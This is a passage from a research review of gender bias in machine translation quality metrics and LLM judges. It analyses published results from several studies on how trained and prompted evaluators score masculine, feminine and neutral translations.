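They also note that target languages rank in much the same order whatever the source, and attribute this to features of the target languages. Arabic, Icelandic and Russian have the largest gaps and French the smallest. But the ranking may largely reflect one metric, rankedCOMET. Its overall normalized difference is 71.09%, while the other eight metrics that ran on all sources average about 6%, so rankedCOMET alone supplies about 60% of the average for Finnish and Turkish sources.

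The high figures for Icelandic and Russian may also have causes other than a general preference for one gender. In Icelandic, some pairs differ by an added "Mr" or "Mrs" that the source does not contain. In Russian, the feminine version of the sentence about a professor keeps the grammatically masculine noun *профессор* and changes only the verb, from *прочитал* to *прочитала*. This combination is correct, but a metric could treat it as an agreement error.

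In GAMBIT+, French has the smallest gaps, while in Jang and colleagues' test, COMETKiwi 22, COMETKiwi 23 XL and MetricX 24 XL all had their lowest ratios in French. The studies used different texts, metrics and measures, and they don't support a general ranking of languages by bias.

### Differences between occupations

For each occupation, Filandrianos and colleagues also report which version scored higher. Averaged over metrics and languages, the ten occupations with the strongest masculine preference are:

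- ships' engineers (+18.0%)
- computer network and systems technicians (+17.3%)
- plumbers and pipe fitters (+16.4%)
- shotfirers and blasters (+16.0%)
- motor vehicle mechanics and repairers (+16.0%)
- air conditioning and refrigeration mechanics (+16.0%)
- electronics mechanics and servicers (+15.7%)
- hunters and trappers (+15.6%)
- sheet metal workers (+15.5%)
- electronics engineering technicians (+15.4%)

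The ten at the other end, where the feminine version scored higher on average, are:

- fashion and other models (−7.2%)
- child care workers (−6.9%)
- midwifery professionals (−4.7%)
- midwifery associate professionals (−4.2%)
- nursing professionals (−3.3%)
- nursing associate professionals (−3.1%)
- cleaning and housekeeping supervisors (−2.7%)
- receptionists (−1.4%)
- domestic cleaners and helpers (−1.1%)
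- secretaries (−0.8%)

Both lists follow stereotypes, but they are far from symmetrical. GAMBIT+ covers more than 400 occupations, and the tenth strongest feminine preference is only 0.8%, so for almost every other occupation the average either favors the masculine or is very close to zero.

The metrics differ widely, which the averages don't show. The next table gives the average of each metric's published figures over the ten occupations in each list. The percentages are best compared within a row because each metric has its own divisor.

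| Metric | Ten most masculine-favored occupations | Ten most feminine-favored occupations |
|---|---|---|
| MetricX-25-QE | +28.4% | −18.2% |
| MetricX-25 | +15.9% | −12.0% |
| UvA-MT | +36.7% | −9.8% |
| COMETKiwi 22 | +9.8% | −2.0% |
| sentinel-cand | +11.2% | −1.3% |
| Polyic-3 | +15.0% | +1.0% |
| Polycand-2 | +13.7% | +1.5% |
| Polycand-1 | +16.3% | +1.6% |
| baseCOMET | +7.3% | +1.7% |
| rankedCOMET | +7.7% | +2.2% |

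The last five metrics in the table favored the masculine on average even in the most feminine-favored occupations. All five scored translations with a male midwife slightly higher than those with a female one. The two MetricX-25 versions instead strongly favored the masculine for some occupations and the feminine for others.

A metric could have an average ratio near 1 on MT-GenEval even if it gives lower scores to both female mechanics and male nurses, because the dataset mixes stereotypically male and female professions. Zaranis and colleagues did not break down their results by profession, so part of MetricX 23's near-parity could come from opposite preferences that cancel out. Sorting the existing scores by profession would be enough to test this.

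### Gender-neutral translations

Most trained metrics also scored neutral translations lower than gendered ones. Zaranis and colleagues compared the two on mGeNTE sentences whose English source leaves gender open. COMETKiwi and xCOMET scored the gendered version significantly higher, while MetricX 23 did not. The gap was again wider for larger COMETKiwi models, and it was widest in Spanish. Jang and colleagues reported ratios of neutral to gendered scores that were all below 1, including those for MetricX 24.

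| Target language | COMETKiwi 22 | COMETKiwi 23 XL | MetricX 24 L | MetricX 24 XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 0.9694 | 0.9436 | 0.9737 | 0.9707 |
| Spanish | 0.9689 | 0.9513 | 0.9805 | 0.9756 |
| German | 0.9737 | 0.9643 | 0.9918 | 0.9877 |

These gaps are harder to interpret than those between masculine and feminine versions, because neutral rewordings change more than gender marking. In Savoldi and colleagues' data, the German *Die Rentner* ("the pensioners") becomes *Die Menschen in Rente* ("the people in retirement"), which is longer and less common. A metric might score it lower for either reason. In Italian, *I pensionati* becomes *Le persone pensionate* ("pensioned people"). The phrase can refer to people of any gender, but *persone* is grammatically feminine, so *pensionate* takes a feminine ending. A metric that penalizes feminine endings could therefore give this neutral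 version a lower score too.

The language models underlying the metrics may have seen the gendered versions in training, which could give those versions another advantage. They come from Europarl, a collection of European Parliament proceedings that translation researchers have used since 2005, whereas professional translators wrote the neutral versions specifically for mGeNTE and its Italian predecessor.

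A better control would be a gendered paraphrase that is as long and unusual as the neutral one. If the metric gave both paraphrases the same score, below that of the original, the rewording would explain the drop. If the neutral paraphrase scored lowest, its neutrality would be the more likely cause.

Researchers also disagree about the ideal ratio. Jang and colleagues aim for a ratio above 1 because it shows a preference for preserving the ambiguity of the source. Zaranis and colleagues likewise accept equal scores only as a minimum. The argument for equal scores is that all the versions are acceptable translations. An MQM rater who found no error in either the gendered or the neutral version would give both the same score, so training a metric on such ratings would not lead it to score the neutral version higher.

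Gain, Appicharla and Ekbal (2026) take a position between these two in *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation*. They argue that a faithful translation should preserve ambiguity in the source if the target language has a natural way to do so. In their example, "Ravi told Mohan that his proposal had been rejected", a translation that makes the proposal Mohan's adds information. But when the grammar forces a choice, or neutrality requires substantial paraphrasing, they accept that several gendered versions can be equally faithful.

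On this view, the right ratio depends on the sentence. It should be above 1 where a neutral wording is natural and has the same meaning, but it could be 1 or lower where the neutral wording is awkward or loses information. A single average over 750 sentences cannot show whether a metric meets that standard. Translators would first have to rate how natural and faithful each neutral version is.

The disagreement matters less than it might seem for current metrics. Their average ratios are below even the minimum of 1, so the main question is how much of the shortfall comes from the rewording.

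### Why masculine versions score higher

The most direct evidence about the cause comes from sentinel-cand, which scores the translation without access to the source. It favored the masculine by an average of 11.2% in the ten occupations with the strongest masculine preference and was close to neutral in the ten at the other end. A mismatch between source and translation cannot explain this result, so the translated text alone is enough to produce a masculine preference.

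This doesn't prove that metrics with access to the source have the same preference for the same reason, but they may use the source less than one would expect. Gain and colleagues tested COMET, which reads the source, the translation and a reference, by replacing the source sentence with an unrelated one. For English–French, its average score fell only from 0.880 to 0.827. When they replaced the reference instead, it fell to 0.383. QE metrics have no reference and presumably use the source more, so the experiment supports this explanation only indirectly.

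A preference based on the translated text could come from how often masculine forms appear. Savoldi and colleagues found that masculine forms are over-represented in the Europarl translations. The language models inside trained metrics learn from large text collections, and if those collections have the same imbalance, the models will treat masculine wording as more typical.

UvA-MT's results support this explanation. It favored the masculine form in all ten top-ranked occupations, by 24.6% to 58.0%. Its score comes from a language model's uncertainty, and such models are usually more certain of common wordings. Its design suggests that it uses no human ratings, in which case its preference cannot come from raters. Frequency could therefore be enough to produce the preference, although it may not be the only cause in metrics fitted to ratings.

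**Human ratings** are another possible cause, because a metric trained on them would learn any preference the raters had. Even fair ratings could have an effect, because translation systems tend to default to the masculine. Raters therefore see relatively few feminine translations, and a metric has fewer examples showing that these can be perfect. None of the three studies asked people to rate the minimal pairs, so the role of human ratings remains untested. If raters scored both versions equally and the metrics didn't, the raters' own preferences would be an unlikely cause.

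Zaranis and colleagues attribute MetricX 23 coming closest to parity to its training on synthetic data. Unlike the COMET metrics, they write, MetricX was also trained on artificial examples in which reference translations receive a perfect score. It may have learned to recognize professional translations in general, and MT-GenEval's masculine and feminine versions are both professional translations. Small differences between them would then have little effect on the score.

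If this explanation is right, MetricX should show larger gaps on translations that professionals did not write. The results for MetricX-25 on GAMBIT+, whose translations come from a language model, fit this prediction. But MetricX-25 is also a different model from MetricX 23, and the GAMBIT+ texts are longer. MetricX 24's ratios of about 0.97 in French are harder to explain, since GATE and MT-GenEval both consist of human translations. Scoring the GAMBIT+ pairs with MetricX 23 would test the explanation more directly.

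**Occupational stereotypes** explain why the preference varies between jobs, but not why it is masculine overall. Their effect is hard to separate from that of word frequency. Texts mention few female plumbers, so the feminine word for "plumber" is rare, and a metric could score it lower because the word is rare or because the metric associates plumbing with men. One way to separate the two causes is to test nouns that have the same form for both genders, such as the Italian *dentista* ("dentist"), where only the article changes (*il dentista*, *la dentista*). If the preference still varied with the stereotype of the job, the rarity of the feminine noun could not be the reason.

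Several of these causes probably act together. The evidence from Sentinel-cand and UvA-MT best supports the explanation that metrics prefer familiar wording in the target language. The results by occupation show that some metrics, especially MetricX-25-QE, have also learned strong associations between jobs and genders.

The newest trained metrics with published results on these questions appear to be those from WMT 2025. For its 2026 evaluation task, WMT again invited researchers to submit difficult test sets for participating teams to score with their metrics. Each contributor could submit at most one million tokens (words or pieces of words), so only a small part of GAMBIT+'s 289,443 pairs would fit. But a sample balanced by occupation would be enough to show whether the newer metrics have the same preferences.

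## Do trained metrics recognise the right gender when the source states it?

When the gender cue is in the sentence itself, trained metrics usually give the correct form the higher score. They make more mistakes when the cue is in the previous sentence. In both cases, most of the metrics tested make more mistakes on sources about women than on sources about men.

### The ACES occupation test

An early test of this ability ran in the opposite direction to most of the later work, from gendered languages into English. Amrhein, Moghe and Guillou (2022), in *ACES*, built a collection of 36,476 test cases for metrics, some of which ask whether a metric can use a gendered source to choose between two English translations:

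- Source: *Der Manager feuerte die Bäckerin.*
- Reference: The manager fired the baker.
- Correct translation: The manager fired the female baker.
- Incorrect translation: The manager fired the male baker.

The reference fits both translations, so only the German source can settle the choice.

The sentences come from WinoMT, an English test set for gender bias in translation systems. One example is "The manager fired the baker because she was too rebellious." Amrhein and colleagues cut everything from "because" onward, added "female" or "male" before the occupation, and used Google Translate to translate the results into German, French and Italian. They then deleted any separate word for "female" or "male" from the translations, so that only grammatical forms such as *die Bäckerin* showed gender. They kept a sentence only if a program judged the gender correct in both the female and male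 versions.

ACES scores each metric from −1 (always wrong) to 1 (always right) and counts ties as wrong. The table shows these scores converted to percentages of correct choices. The 2023 rows come from a second *ACES* paper, in which Amrhein, Moghe and Guillou (2023) repeated the test on newer metrics.

| Metric | Test year | Woman, stereotypically male job | Woman, stereotypically female job | Man, stereotypically female job | Man, stereotypically male job |
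|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetricX XXL, fitted to 2015–19 ratings (with reference) | 2022 | 2.8% | 38.6% | 61.7% | 97.1% |
| COMET-22 (with reference) | 2022 | 97.0% | 100.0% | 18.6% | 68.7% |
| COMETKiwi 22 (QE) | 2022 | 98.2% | 98.9% | 89.7% | 96.9% |
| MetricX-23 (with reference) | 2023 | 6.8% | 46.9% | 53.1% | 93.5% |
| MetricX-23-QE | 2023 | 98.7% | 99.8% | 55.8% | 90.8% |
| COMETKiwi 22 (QE) | 2023 | 99.5% | 99.9% | 41.4% | 72.0% |
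| COMETKiwi 23 XL (QE) | 2023 | 97.6% | 99.5% | 69.0% | 94.6% |
| COMETKiwi 23 XXL (QE) | 2023 | 96.6% | 99.8% | 62.0% | 89.8% |

The 2022 MetricX behaved almost exactly like a metric that ignores the source. Such a metric would choose the same English sentence for a male and a female baker, so it would be right about one and wrong about the other. For stereotypically male jobs, MetricX chose "male" about 97% of the time, whichever gender the source gave. For stereotypically female jobs, it chose "male" about 62% of the time, so stereotypes affected its choice but the source did not. MetricX-23 shows the same pattern.

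Amrhein and colleagues found that metrics which seemed not to use the source rarely chose between genders at random. Most had a strong bias toward one gender, and for some that gender was female. Quality estimation (QE) metrics did much better overall because they have no reference translation to rely on.

The low scores for men are weak evidence of a bias against men. The German *der Bäcker* can mean a baker of unspecified gender, whereas *die Bäckerin* can only mean a woman. "Male baker" may therefore add emphasis that the source lacks, so a lower score could be reasonable.

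COMETKiwi 22's score for men in stereotypically female jobs also fell from 89.7% to 41.4% between the two tests, although both papers describe the metric as the same combination of models. The 2023 organizers may have run a different released version.

A metric can score the right gender higher every time and still penalise the wrong one only slightly. *DEMETR* (Karpinska, Raj and colleagues, 2022) tested for this by introducing 35 kinds of error into English translations, one error at a time. It classes a wrong-gender pronoun as critical, the highest level of severity, along with a wrong number or name. Some of the 14 metrics tested did not reliably separate critical errors from minor ones, such as missing punctuation. BERTScore, which compares a translation with a reference using a language model's internal representations, was relatively insensitive to changes of gender.

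### Cues inside the sentence

The main evidence for translation from English comes from three experiments by Zaranis and colleagues on seven trained QE metrics. The first uses MT-GenEval's counterfactual subset, in which the sentence itself states the gender.

The third experiment replaces the professional translations with Google Translate output. The table shows results for both, averaged over eight languages. Φ is the error rate on feminine sources divided by the error rate on masculine ones.

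| Metric | Error rate, human translations | Φ, human translations | Error rate, Google Translate | Φ, Google Translate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMETKiwi 22 | 0.11 | 1.70 | 0.13 | 1.34 |
| COMETKiwi 23 XL | 0.09 | 1.18 | 0.11 | 1.60 |
| COMETKiwi 23 XXL | 0.07 | 0.87 | 0.09 | 1.62 |
| xCOMET XL | 0.10 | 1.81 | 0.12 | 1.96 |
| xCOMET XXL | 0.08 | 1.32 | 0.10 | 1.23 |
| MetricX 23 L | 0.31 | 1.25 | 0.34 | 1.17 |
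| MetricX 23 XL | 0.12 | 1.19 | 0.14 | 1.33 |

On human translations, COMETKiwi 23 XXL made the fewest errors and was the only metric with an average Φ below 1. But its Φ ranged from 0.27 in Arabic to 2.00 in Russian, and it made significantly more errors on feminine sources in two of the eight languages.

Larger COMETKiwi models made fewer errors and had lower values of Φ, but on ambiguous sources they favored the masculine more strongly. One explanation is that larger models respond more to gendered wording in general, which would make them better at using a gender cue in the source but also more biased toward the masculine when there is no cue.

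Zaranis and colleagues also compared the scores of correct translations only, dividing the average score for sentences about women by the average for the matching sentences about men. The ratios ranged from 0.988 for xCOMET XL to 1.003 for COMETKiwi 23 XXL. A clear gender cue in the source therefore removes most of the score gap between correct feminine and correct masculine translations, so the metrics must use the source to some extent. When the source is ambiguous, the gap may still come mostly from the translated text.

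### Machine-translated sentences

For the Google Translate experiment, Zaranis and colleagues kept only pairs in which both translations had the correct gender and fell into the same BLEU quality band. Within each band, they also checked that BLEU scores did not differ significantly between genders. Of the 2,400 pairs, 1,178 remained.

All seven metrics made more errors on feminine sources. Their total error rates were only 0.02 or 0.03 higher than on human translations, so their ability to recognize gender does not depend on professional wording.

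COMETKiwi 23 XXL's Φ rose from 0.87 to 1.62, but this is weak evidence that the metric treats machine translations less fairly. The increase depends on French (4.0) and Arabic (3.0), while the other six languages average 0.99. With about 150 pairs per language and an error rate near 9%, a few sentences can produce a ratio of 3 or 4.

The filter may also make the test too easy. It removes every sentence in which Google Translate chose the wrong gender, and a metric may be most likely to make the same mistake on those sentences. A metric's errors matter most there, because developers need it to catch the translation system's mistakes.

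### Cues in the preceding sentence

In the second experiment, the gender cue is in the sentence before the one being translated. Zaranis and colleagues added that sentence to the start of both the source and the translation. When adding it to the translation, they either left it in English or translated it first.

| Metric | English context: total errors | Masculine sources | Feminine sources | Translated context: total errors | Masculine sources | Feminine sources |
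|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMETKiwi 22 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| COMETKiwi 23 XL | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.24 |
| COMETKiwi 23 XXL | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| xCOMET XL | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.37 |
| xCOMET XXL | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| MetricX 23 L | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.39 |
| MetricX 23 XL | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.32 |

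Every metric has a higher error rate when the gender cue is outside the sentence than when it is inside. With English context, xCOMET XL was wrong on 45% of feminine sources, barely better than chance, but on only 11% of masculine ones.

Translating the context can improve a metric's accuracy while worsening the gender disparity, as it did for COMETKiwi 22. The metric's total error rate fell from 0.28 to 0.19, but its Φ rose from 0.84 to 6.68, because errors fell from 32% to 10% on masculine sources and rose from 25% to 28% on feminine ones.

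Two separate changes explain this result. With English context, the metric scored the feminine version higher for 75% of feminine sources and 32% of masculine ones, a difference of 43 percentage points. With translated context, the figures were 72% and 10%, a 62-point difference. The metric responded more strongly to the stated gender, which reduced its total errors. But it also chose the feminine version less often overall, in 41% of cases instead of just over half, so most of the remaining errors were on sources about women.

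Zaranis and colleagues suggest that the translated context introduces a masculine bias. Their main results use the translation model NLLB-200 3.3B, but Google Translate produced similar trends, so the cause is unlikely to be specific to one system. Another possibility is that text in two languages disrupts the metric's usual masculine preference, which returns once everything is in the target language. Human translations of the preceding sentences would help separate the two explanations, because if the disparity remained, errors in the machine-translated context could not be the cause.

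The researchers conclude that translated context worsens gender disparities for all seven metrics. This holds for Φ, which they calculate by averaging the ratios for eight languages, but the disparity in average error rates clearly worsens only for COMETKiwi 22, COMETKiwi 23 XL and MetricX 23 L, the three metrics that made more errors on masculine sources when the context was in English. For xCOMET XL, errors fell for both genders and the ratio between the average rates stayed at about 4.1, although its published Φ rose from 4.53 to 7.03. For xCOMET XXL and MetricX 23 XL, the ratio between the average rates fell.

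Translating the context did not always improve accuracy. It left the total error rates of COMETKiwi 23 XXL and xCOMET XXL unchanged and raised that of MetricX 23 XL from 0.22 to 0.28. Arabic was an exception to the general pattern, as five of the seven metrics made fewer errors on feminine sources than on masculine ones when the context was translated.

### Accuracy and parity together

Equal scores for masculine and feminine translations of an ambiguous source can mean that a metric is unbiased, or that it is barely sensitive to gendered wording. Distinguishing between these explanations requires testing the metric on sources that state the gender.

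Zaranis and colleagues plotted each evaluator's error rate with English context against its distance from parity. MetricX 23 L and XL both came close to parity on ambiguous sources, but L had an error rate of 0.39 on sources that stated the gender, so its closeness to parity is weak evidence of fairness. Among the least biased evaluators, only MetricX 23 XL had an error rate below 0.25.

They also recommend COMETKiwi 23 XXL because no other evaluator was both more accurate and closer to parity. But the most accurate evaluator always meets this condition, however biased it is. COMETKiwi 23 XXL had the lowest error rate, 0.14, and also the strongest masculine preference in its family on ambiguous sources.

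COMETKiwi 23 XXL is better for finding wrong genders when the source states the right one, while MetricX 23 XL is safer for filtering text that often leaves gender unstated. Neither is equally reliable for men and women when the gender cue is in the preceding sentence. With English context, COMETKiwi's error rate was 0.19 on feminine sources and 0.09 on masculine ones, and MetricX's was 0.26 on feminine sources and 0.17 on masculine ones.

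Filandrianos and colleagues analyzed MetricX-25 and other metrics on GAMBIT+, whose sources all leave gender open. The results therefore cannot show whether these metrics recognize a wrong gender when the source states the right one.

### Failures in particular languages

A metric can do well on average over eight languages and still hardly work in one of them. Jang and colleagues tested four trained metrics on the counterfactual subset of MT-GenEval and reported the percentage of sources for which the correct translation scored strictly higher.

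| Target language | COMETKiwi 22 | COMETKiwi 23 XL | MetricX 24 L | MetricX 24 XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 95.0% | 95.0% | 34.1% | 94.2% |
| German | 99.2% | 98.7% | 97.6% | 98.5% |
| Hindi | 55.3% | 73.1% | 74.0% | 78.9% |

MetricX 24 L's 34.1% accuracy in Arabic is worse than chance, and a masculine preference alone cannot explain it. Half the sources are about women, so a metric that always scored the masculine version higher would be right 50% of the time. To fall below that, MetricX 24 L must either produce many ties, which count as errors, or score the wrong version higher more often than the right one. A tie would only fail to penalise the wrong gender, whereas a higher score would reward it. Publishing the number of ties would show which is happening.

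The Arabic test pairs are unlikely to be the problem, because MetricX 24 XL scored 94.2% in Arabic. The smaller model, MetricX 24 L, scored 97.6% in German, so someone who checked it only in German could reasonably conclude that it recognizes gender well and miss the failure in Arabic.

Hindi was difficult for all four metrics, which suggests that the language or the test data contributed to the errors, as well as the models. Hindi uses the same pronoun for "he" and "she" and shows gender mainly through verb endings, adjectives and some nouns. German translations often contain *er* ("he") or *sie* ("she"), which gives a metric a clearer signal.

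The Hindi results also show why parity needs to be checked against accuracy. On ambiguous sources, MetricX 24 XL had almost the same feminine-to-masculine score ratio in Hindi (0.9989) as in German (0.9986). When the source stated the gender, the metric chose the right one for 98.5% of German sources but only 78.9% of Hindi ones. The ratio near 1 is good evidence of fairness in German, but in Hindi it may partly reflect a weak response to gendered words.

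Hindi could also distort COMETKiwi 22's overall result. If the metric's Hindi error rate in Zaranis and colleagues' test was close to the 44.7% that Jang and colleagues found, Hindi accounted for about half of its errors across the eight languages. In Hindi, the metric made fewer errors on feminine sources than on masculine ones, with a Φ of 0.68. Its total errors across all eight languages might then be split almost equally between feminine and masculine sources, even though the published average Φ is 1.70. An equal split overall would be of little use to a developer working in Spanish, where the metric's Φ was 1.91.

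## Are prompted language models fairer judges than trained metrics?

Published tests provide no evidence that prompted language models are fairer judges than trained metrics. When the source leaves a person's gender open, LLM judges, like trained metrics, score masculine translations higher on average. When the source states the gender, they often give the right and wrong forms the same score, more often when the person is a woman.

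### What the GEMBA prompts ask for

*Large Language Models Are State-of-the-Art Evaluators of Translation Quality* (Kocmi and Federmann, 2023) introduced the direct-assessment prompt GEMBA-DA. The prompt names the two languages, explains what scores of 0 and 100 mean, gives the source and the translation, and ends with "Score:". The model replies with a number, sometimes followed by an explanation. It scores one segment at a time, and a translation system's score is the average over its segments. With GPT-4 and no reference, these averages ranked 87.6% of system pairs in the same order as human raters, compared with 78.8% for COMETKiwi. GPT models older than GPT-3.5 did little better than guessing.

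*GEMBA-MQM* (Kocmi and Federmann, 2023) prompts a language model to list a translation's errors instead of giving a score. The prompt uses the same three worked examples for every language pair. As in human MQM, each error gets a category and a severity, and a formula turns the list into a score, typically by counting 25 points for a critical error, 5 for a major one and 1 for a minor one.

Neither prompt mentions gender, so the penalty for a wrong gender depends on the model. GEMBA-MQM defines a critical error as one that prevents the reader from understanding the text, a major error as one that disrupts its flow, and a minor error as one that does neither. An Italian translation that calls a woman by the masculine *accademico* is still fluent and easy to understand, so a model that applied these definitions literally would label the error minor and deduct 1 point. By contrast, the DEMETR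 test set puts a wrong-gender pronoun in its most severe class.

### Results with GEMBA-DA

Zaranis and colleagues gave the GEMBA-DA prompt to three open-weight models (Mistral 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 70B) and to the May 2024 version of GPT-4o. When a source's gender cue was in the preceding sentence, they added that sentence to the prompt. They tried two wordings of this longer prompt and found no significant difference between them.

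The table gives averages over eight languages. Φ is again the ratio of feminine to masculine error rates, and ties count as errors.

| Judge | Errors, cue in sentence | Φ, cue in sentence | Errors, cue in preceding sentence | Masculine sources | Feminine sources | Φ, cue in preceding sentence | Ties, cue in preceding sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.74 | 1.13 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.96 | 1.22 | 85% |
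| Gemma 2 9B | 0.28 | 1.36 | 0.57 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 2.71 | 50% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.31 | 1.16 | 0.61 | 0.38 | 0.81 | 2.20 | 55% |
| GPT-4o | 0.16 | 1.15 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 0.61 | 2.64 | 38% |

GPT-4o made the fewest errors of the four language models, but six of the seven trained metrics in the same study outperformed it when the gender cue was in the sentence itself, and all seven did when the cue was in the preceding sentence. The second result is surprising because trained metrics normally process one sentence at a time, while language models routinely process long texts.

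When the source left gender open, the judges' preference for masculine translations was weakest in Mistral 7B, stronger in Gemma 2 9B and strongest in Llama 3.1 70B. Size may not explain this order, because the three models come from different developers. Mistral 7B's average feminine-to-masculine score ratio was 0.9961, very close to parity, but this may only reflect how rarely it distinguishes the two forms. That is probably also why it was the only one of the four judges that did not score gendered translations significantly higher than neutral ones.

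### Why LLM judges give so many ties

GEMBA-DA allows any score from 0 to 100, but the judges mostly gave 85, 90, 95 or 100, which hides small differences. Suppose a judge rates the wrong form 2 points below the right one, then rounds both scores to the nearest 5. Scores of 96 and 94 both become 95, while 93 and 91 become 95 and 90. On average, rounding would hide a 2-point difference in three cases out of five. Language models don't literally round their scores, but using only a few values has the same effect.

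GPT-4o's predecessor, GPT-4, also gave many translations the same score. Kocmi and Federmann found that when GPT-4 scored translations without a reference, 60.6% of its scores were exactly 95, another 14.1% were 100 and 13.0% were 90. With this distribution, even two translations picked at random would tie about 41% of the time. The prompt can still rank whole systems well, because the average over thousands of segments reflects how often a system falls short of 95. A gender test can't rely on such an average because it compares two scores for one sentence.

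Ties account for most of the judges' errors when the cue is in the preceding sentence. GPT-4o's error rate was 44% and its tie rate 38%, so it scored the wrong form higher in about 6% of cases. The figure was about 6% for Llama 3.1 70B, 7% for Gemma 2 9B and 3% for Mistral 7B. COMETKiwi 23 XXL, the most accurate trained metric in this test, had no ties. It scored the wrong form higher in 14% of cases, more than twice as often as GPT-4o, but it scored the right form higher in 86%, compared with 56% for GPT-4o.

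Ties are also more common for feminine sources than for masculine ones. GPT-4o tied on at least about half of the feminine sources, even assuming that all its outright wrong choices concerned women. It tied on at most 24% of the masculine sources, because that was its total error rate there. For Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 70B, the same calculation gives at least two-thirds of feminine sources and at most 38% of masculine ones.

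A masculine preference combined with coarse scores would produce this pattern. If the context is about a man, the preference and the cue both favor the masculine form, which may be enough to separate the scores by 5 points. If it is about a woman, the cue favors the feminine form but the preference favors the masculine, so the two can cancel out and leave both versions on 95. Zaranis and colleagues did not publish ties separately for each gender, so the estimate is unconfirmed.

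How much a tie matters depends on how the scores are used. A judge that gives both versions 95 doesn't help a developer catch wrong genders, because it has in effect approved the wrong version. A tie does less harm when a program is choosing between two versions, provided it breaks the tie at random or asks a person. Zaranis and colleagues advise against using GEMBA-prompted models wherever gender is crucial. Their evidence supports this advice for GEMBA-DA, the only prompt they tested. They left prompts with worked examples and prompts based on MQM for later work.

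### Results with GEMBA-MQM

Jang and colleagues tested GEMBA-MQM alongside their four trained metrics. They used OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and repeated one test with o3, an OpenAI model that reasons before answering. The accuracy column covers sources that state the gender.

| Target language | Feminine-to-masculine ratio, GPT-4.1-mini | Feminine-to-masculine ratio, o3 | Neutral-to-gendered ratio, GPT-4.1-mini | Accuracy on explicit sources, GPT-4.1-mini |
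|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 0.9737 | 0.9738 | 0.9801 | – |
| French | 0.9658 | 0.9723 | – | – |
| Italian | 0.9695 | 0.9660 | 0.9797 | – |
| Arabic | 0.9700 | 0.9767 | – | 88.5% |
| German | 0.9749 | 0.9772 | 0.9820 | 94.0% |
| Hindi | 0.9740 | 0.9762 | – | 72.0% |

GPT-4.1-mini's average feminine-to-masculine ratio is 0.9713, which is further from parity than COMETKiwi 22's 0.9851 but closer than COMETKiwi 23 XL's 0.9546. Its masculine bias is therefore within the range of the trained metrics. This bias varies very little across languages, whereas the trained metrics came much closer to parity in German and Hindi than in French.

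Switching to o3, a stronger model that does more reasoning, did not remove the preference. It raised the average only to 0.9737 and made the ratio slightly worse in Italian.

These ratios are harder to excuse than those of a trained metric, because GEMBA-MQM is supposed to deduct points only for errors. Neither the masculine nor the feminine translation of an ambiguous sentence contains a gender error, so a lower average for the feminine translations means the model reported more errors in them, or more severe ones. If scores start at 100 and each major error deducts 5 points, a gap of nearly 3 points equals one extra major error in more than half of the feminine translations.

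A model may mark correct words as errors because they are unusual. An early version of the GEMBA-MQM prompt included an error category for local conventions, such as currencies and dates. Kocmi and Federmann found that GPT-3.5 Turbo put 32% of all its errors there and misused the category. For example, it flagged "euros" in a correct translation of a Czech sentence about an admission price. They suspected that it was marking anything unusual for the language. When they removed the category, the model moved about half of these errors to other categories and dropped the rest. A judge that does this could also report a rare feminine noun such as *brigadiera* as awkward style or wrong terminology. Reading the error lists for the feminine versions would show whether this happens, since GEMBA-MQM, unlike GEMBA-DA, records each deduction.

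When the source stated the gender, GPT-4.1-mini averaged 84.8% accuracy over three languages. COMETKiwi 22 averaged 83.2%, which was lower only because it did very badly in Hindi. GPT-4.1-mini was less accurate than three of the four trained metrics in Arabic and all four in German.

### Agreement with human raters is a separate property

GEMBA-MQM did much better in a different test from the same study. Jang and colleagues compared each evaluator's scores with professional MQM ratings of English–German translations from WMT 2023, which cover 14 systems and 557 segments per system. On a measure combining system-level and segment-level agreement, GEMBA-MQM with GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.830, the highest in the comparison. The four trained metrics scored between 0.734 and 0.764.

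English–German is also the only language pair in the study with both gender tests and human ratings. Among these five evaluators, GEMBA-MQM agreed most closely with the human raters, but it also had the strongest masculine preference when the source was ambiguous and was the least accurate when the source stated the gender. The preference result is less certain than the accuracy result because it relies on score ratios, which depend on each evaluator's scale.

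The two results are compatible because they depend on different parts of a translation. Agreement with human raters depends mainly on mistranslations, omissions and grammar errors, and most segments in an ordinary test set probably contain no choice of gender. An evaluator could therefore misjudge every such choice and still agree with the raters almost as often. Human raters may also share the masculine preference, and an evaluator with the same preference would then agree with them more. High agreement is therefore no evidence of gender fairness, and a developer who switches from COMETKiwi 22 to GEMBA-MQM to improve agreement may make the evaluation less fair.

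Results also depend on the model being prompted. In a test on translations from Pali, *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* found that GEMBA's ability to find bad translations depended on the strength of the scoring model. A gender result for GEMBA with GPT-4o may therefore not hold for a newer model, which could do better or worse with the same prompt.

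### Favoring a person because of their gender

The tests above measure whether a judge prefers one gendered form of a word. Outside translation, "gender bias" in an evaluator usually means that it favors a person because of their gender, or that it fails to mark down sexist and stereotyped content. A judge can have any one of these problems without the others.

Hiring studies test whether models favor some people over others, and some find that they favor women. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) had five models score pairs of identically qualified job applicants in a Japanese setting, one with a female name and one with a male name. Female-named candidates scored 0.162 points higher on average over 2,976 pairs. The effect was largest for GPT-4o, at 0.38 standard deviations of the within-pair difference, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.6 (0.34), Gemini 2.5 Flash (0.31) and DeepSeek-V3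 (0.15). Llama 3.3 70B showed no significant preference.

GPT-4o therefore favored women as applicants but masculine forms in translations. These results are compatible. A woman's name on a résumé makes it clear that the applicant is a woman, and the model's developers may have trained it not to discriminate against women in such cases. An Italian word ending changes how common or natural a sentence seems, and a model can react to that without treating the sentence as a decision about a person. This means a model can pass a hiring test and still show gender bias when judging translations.

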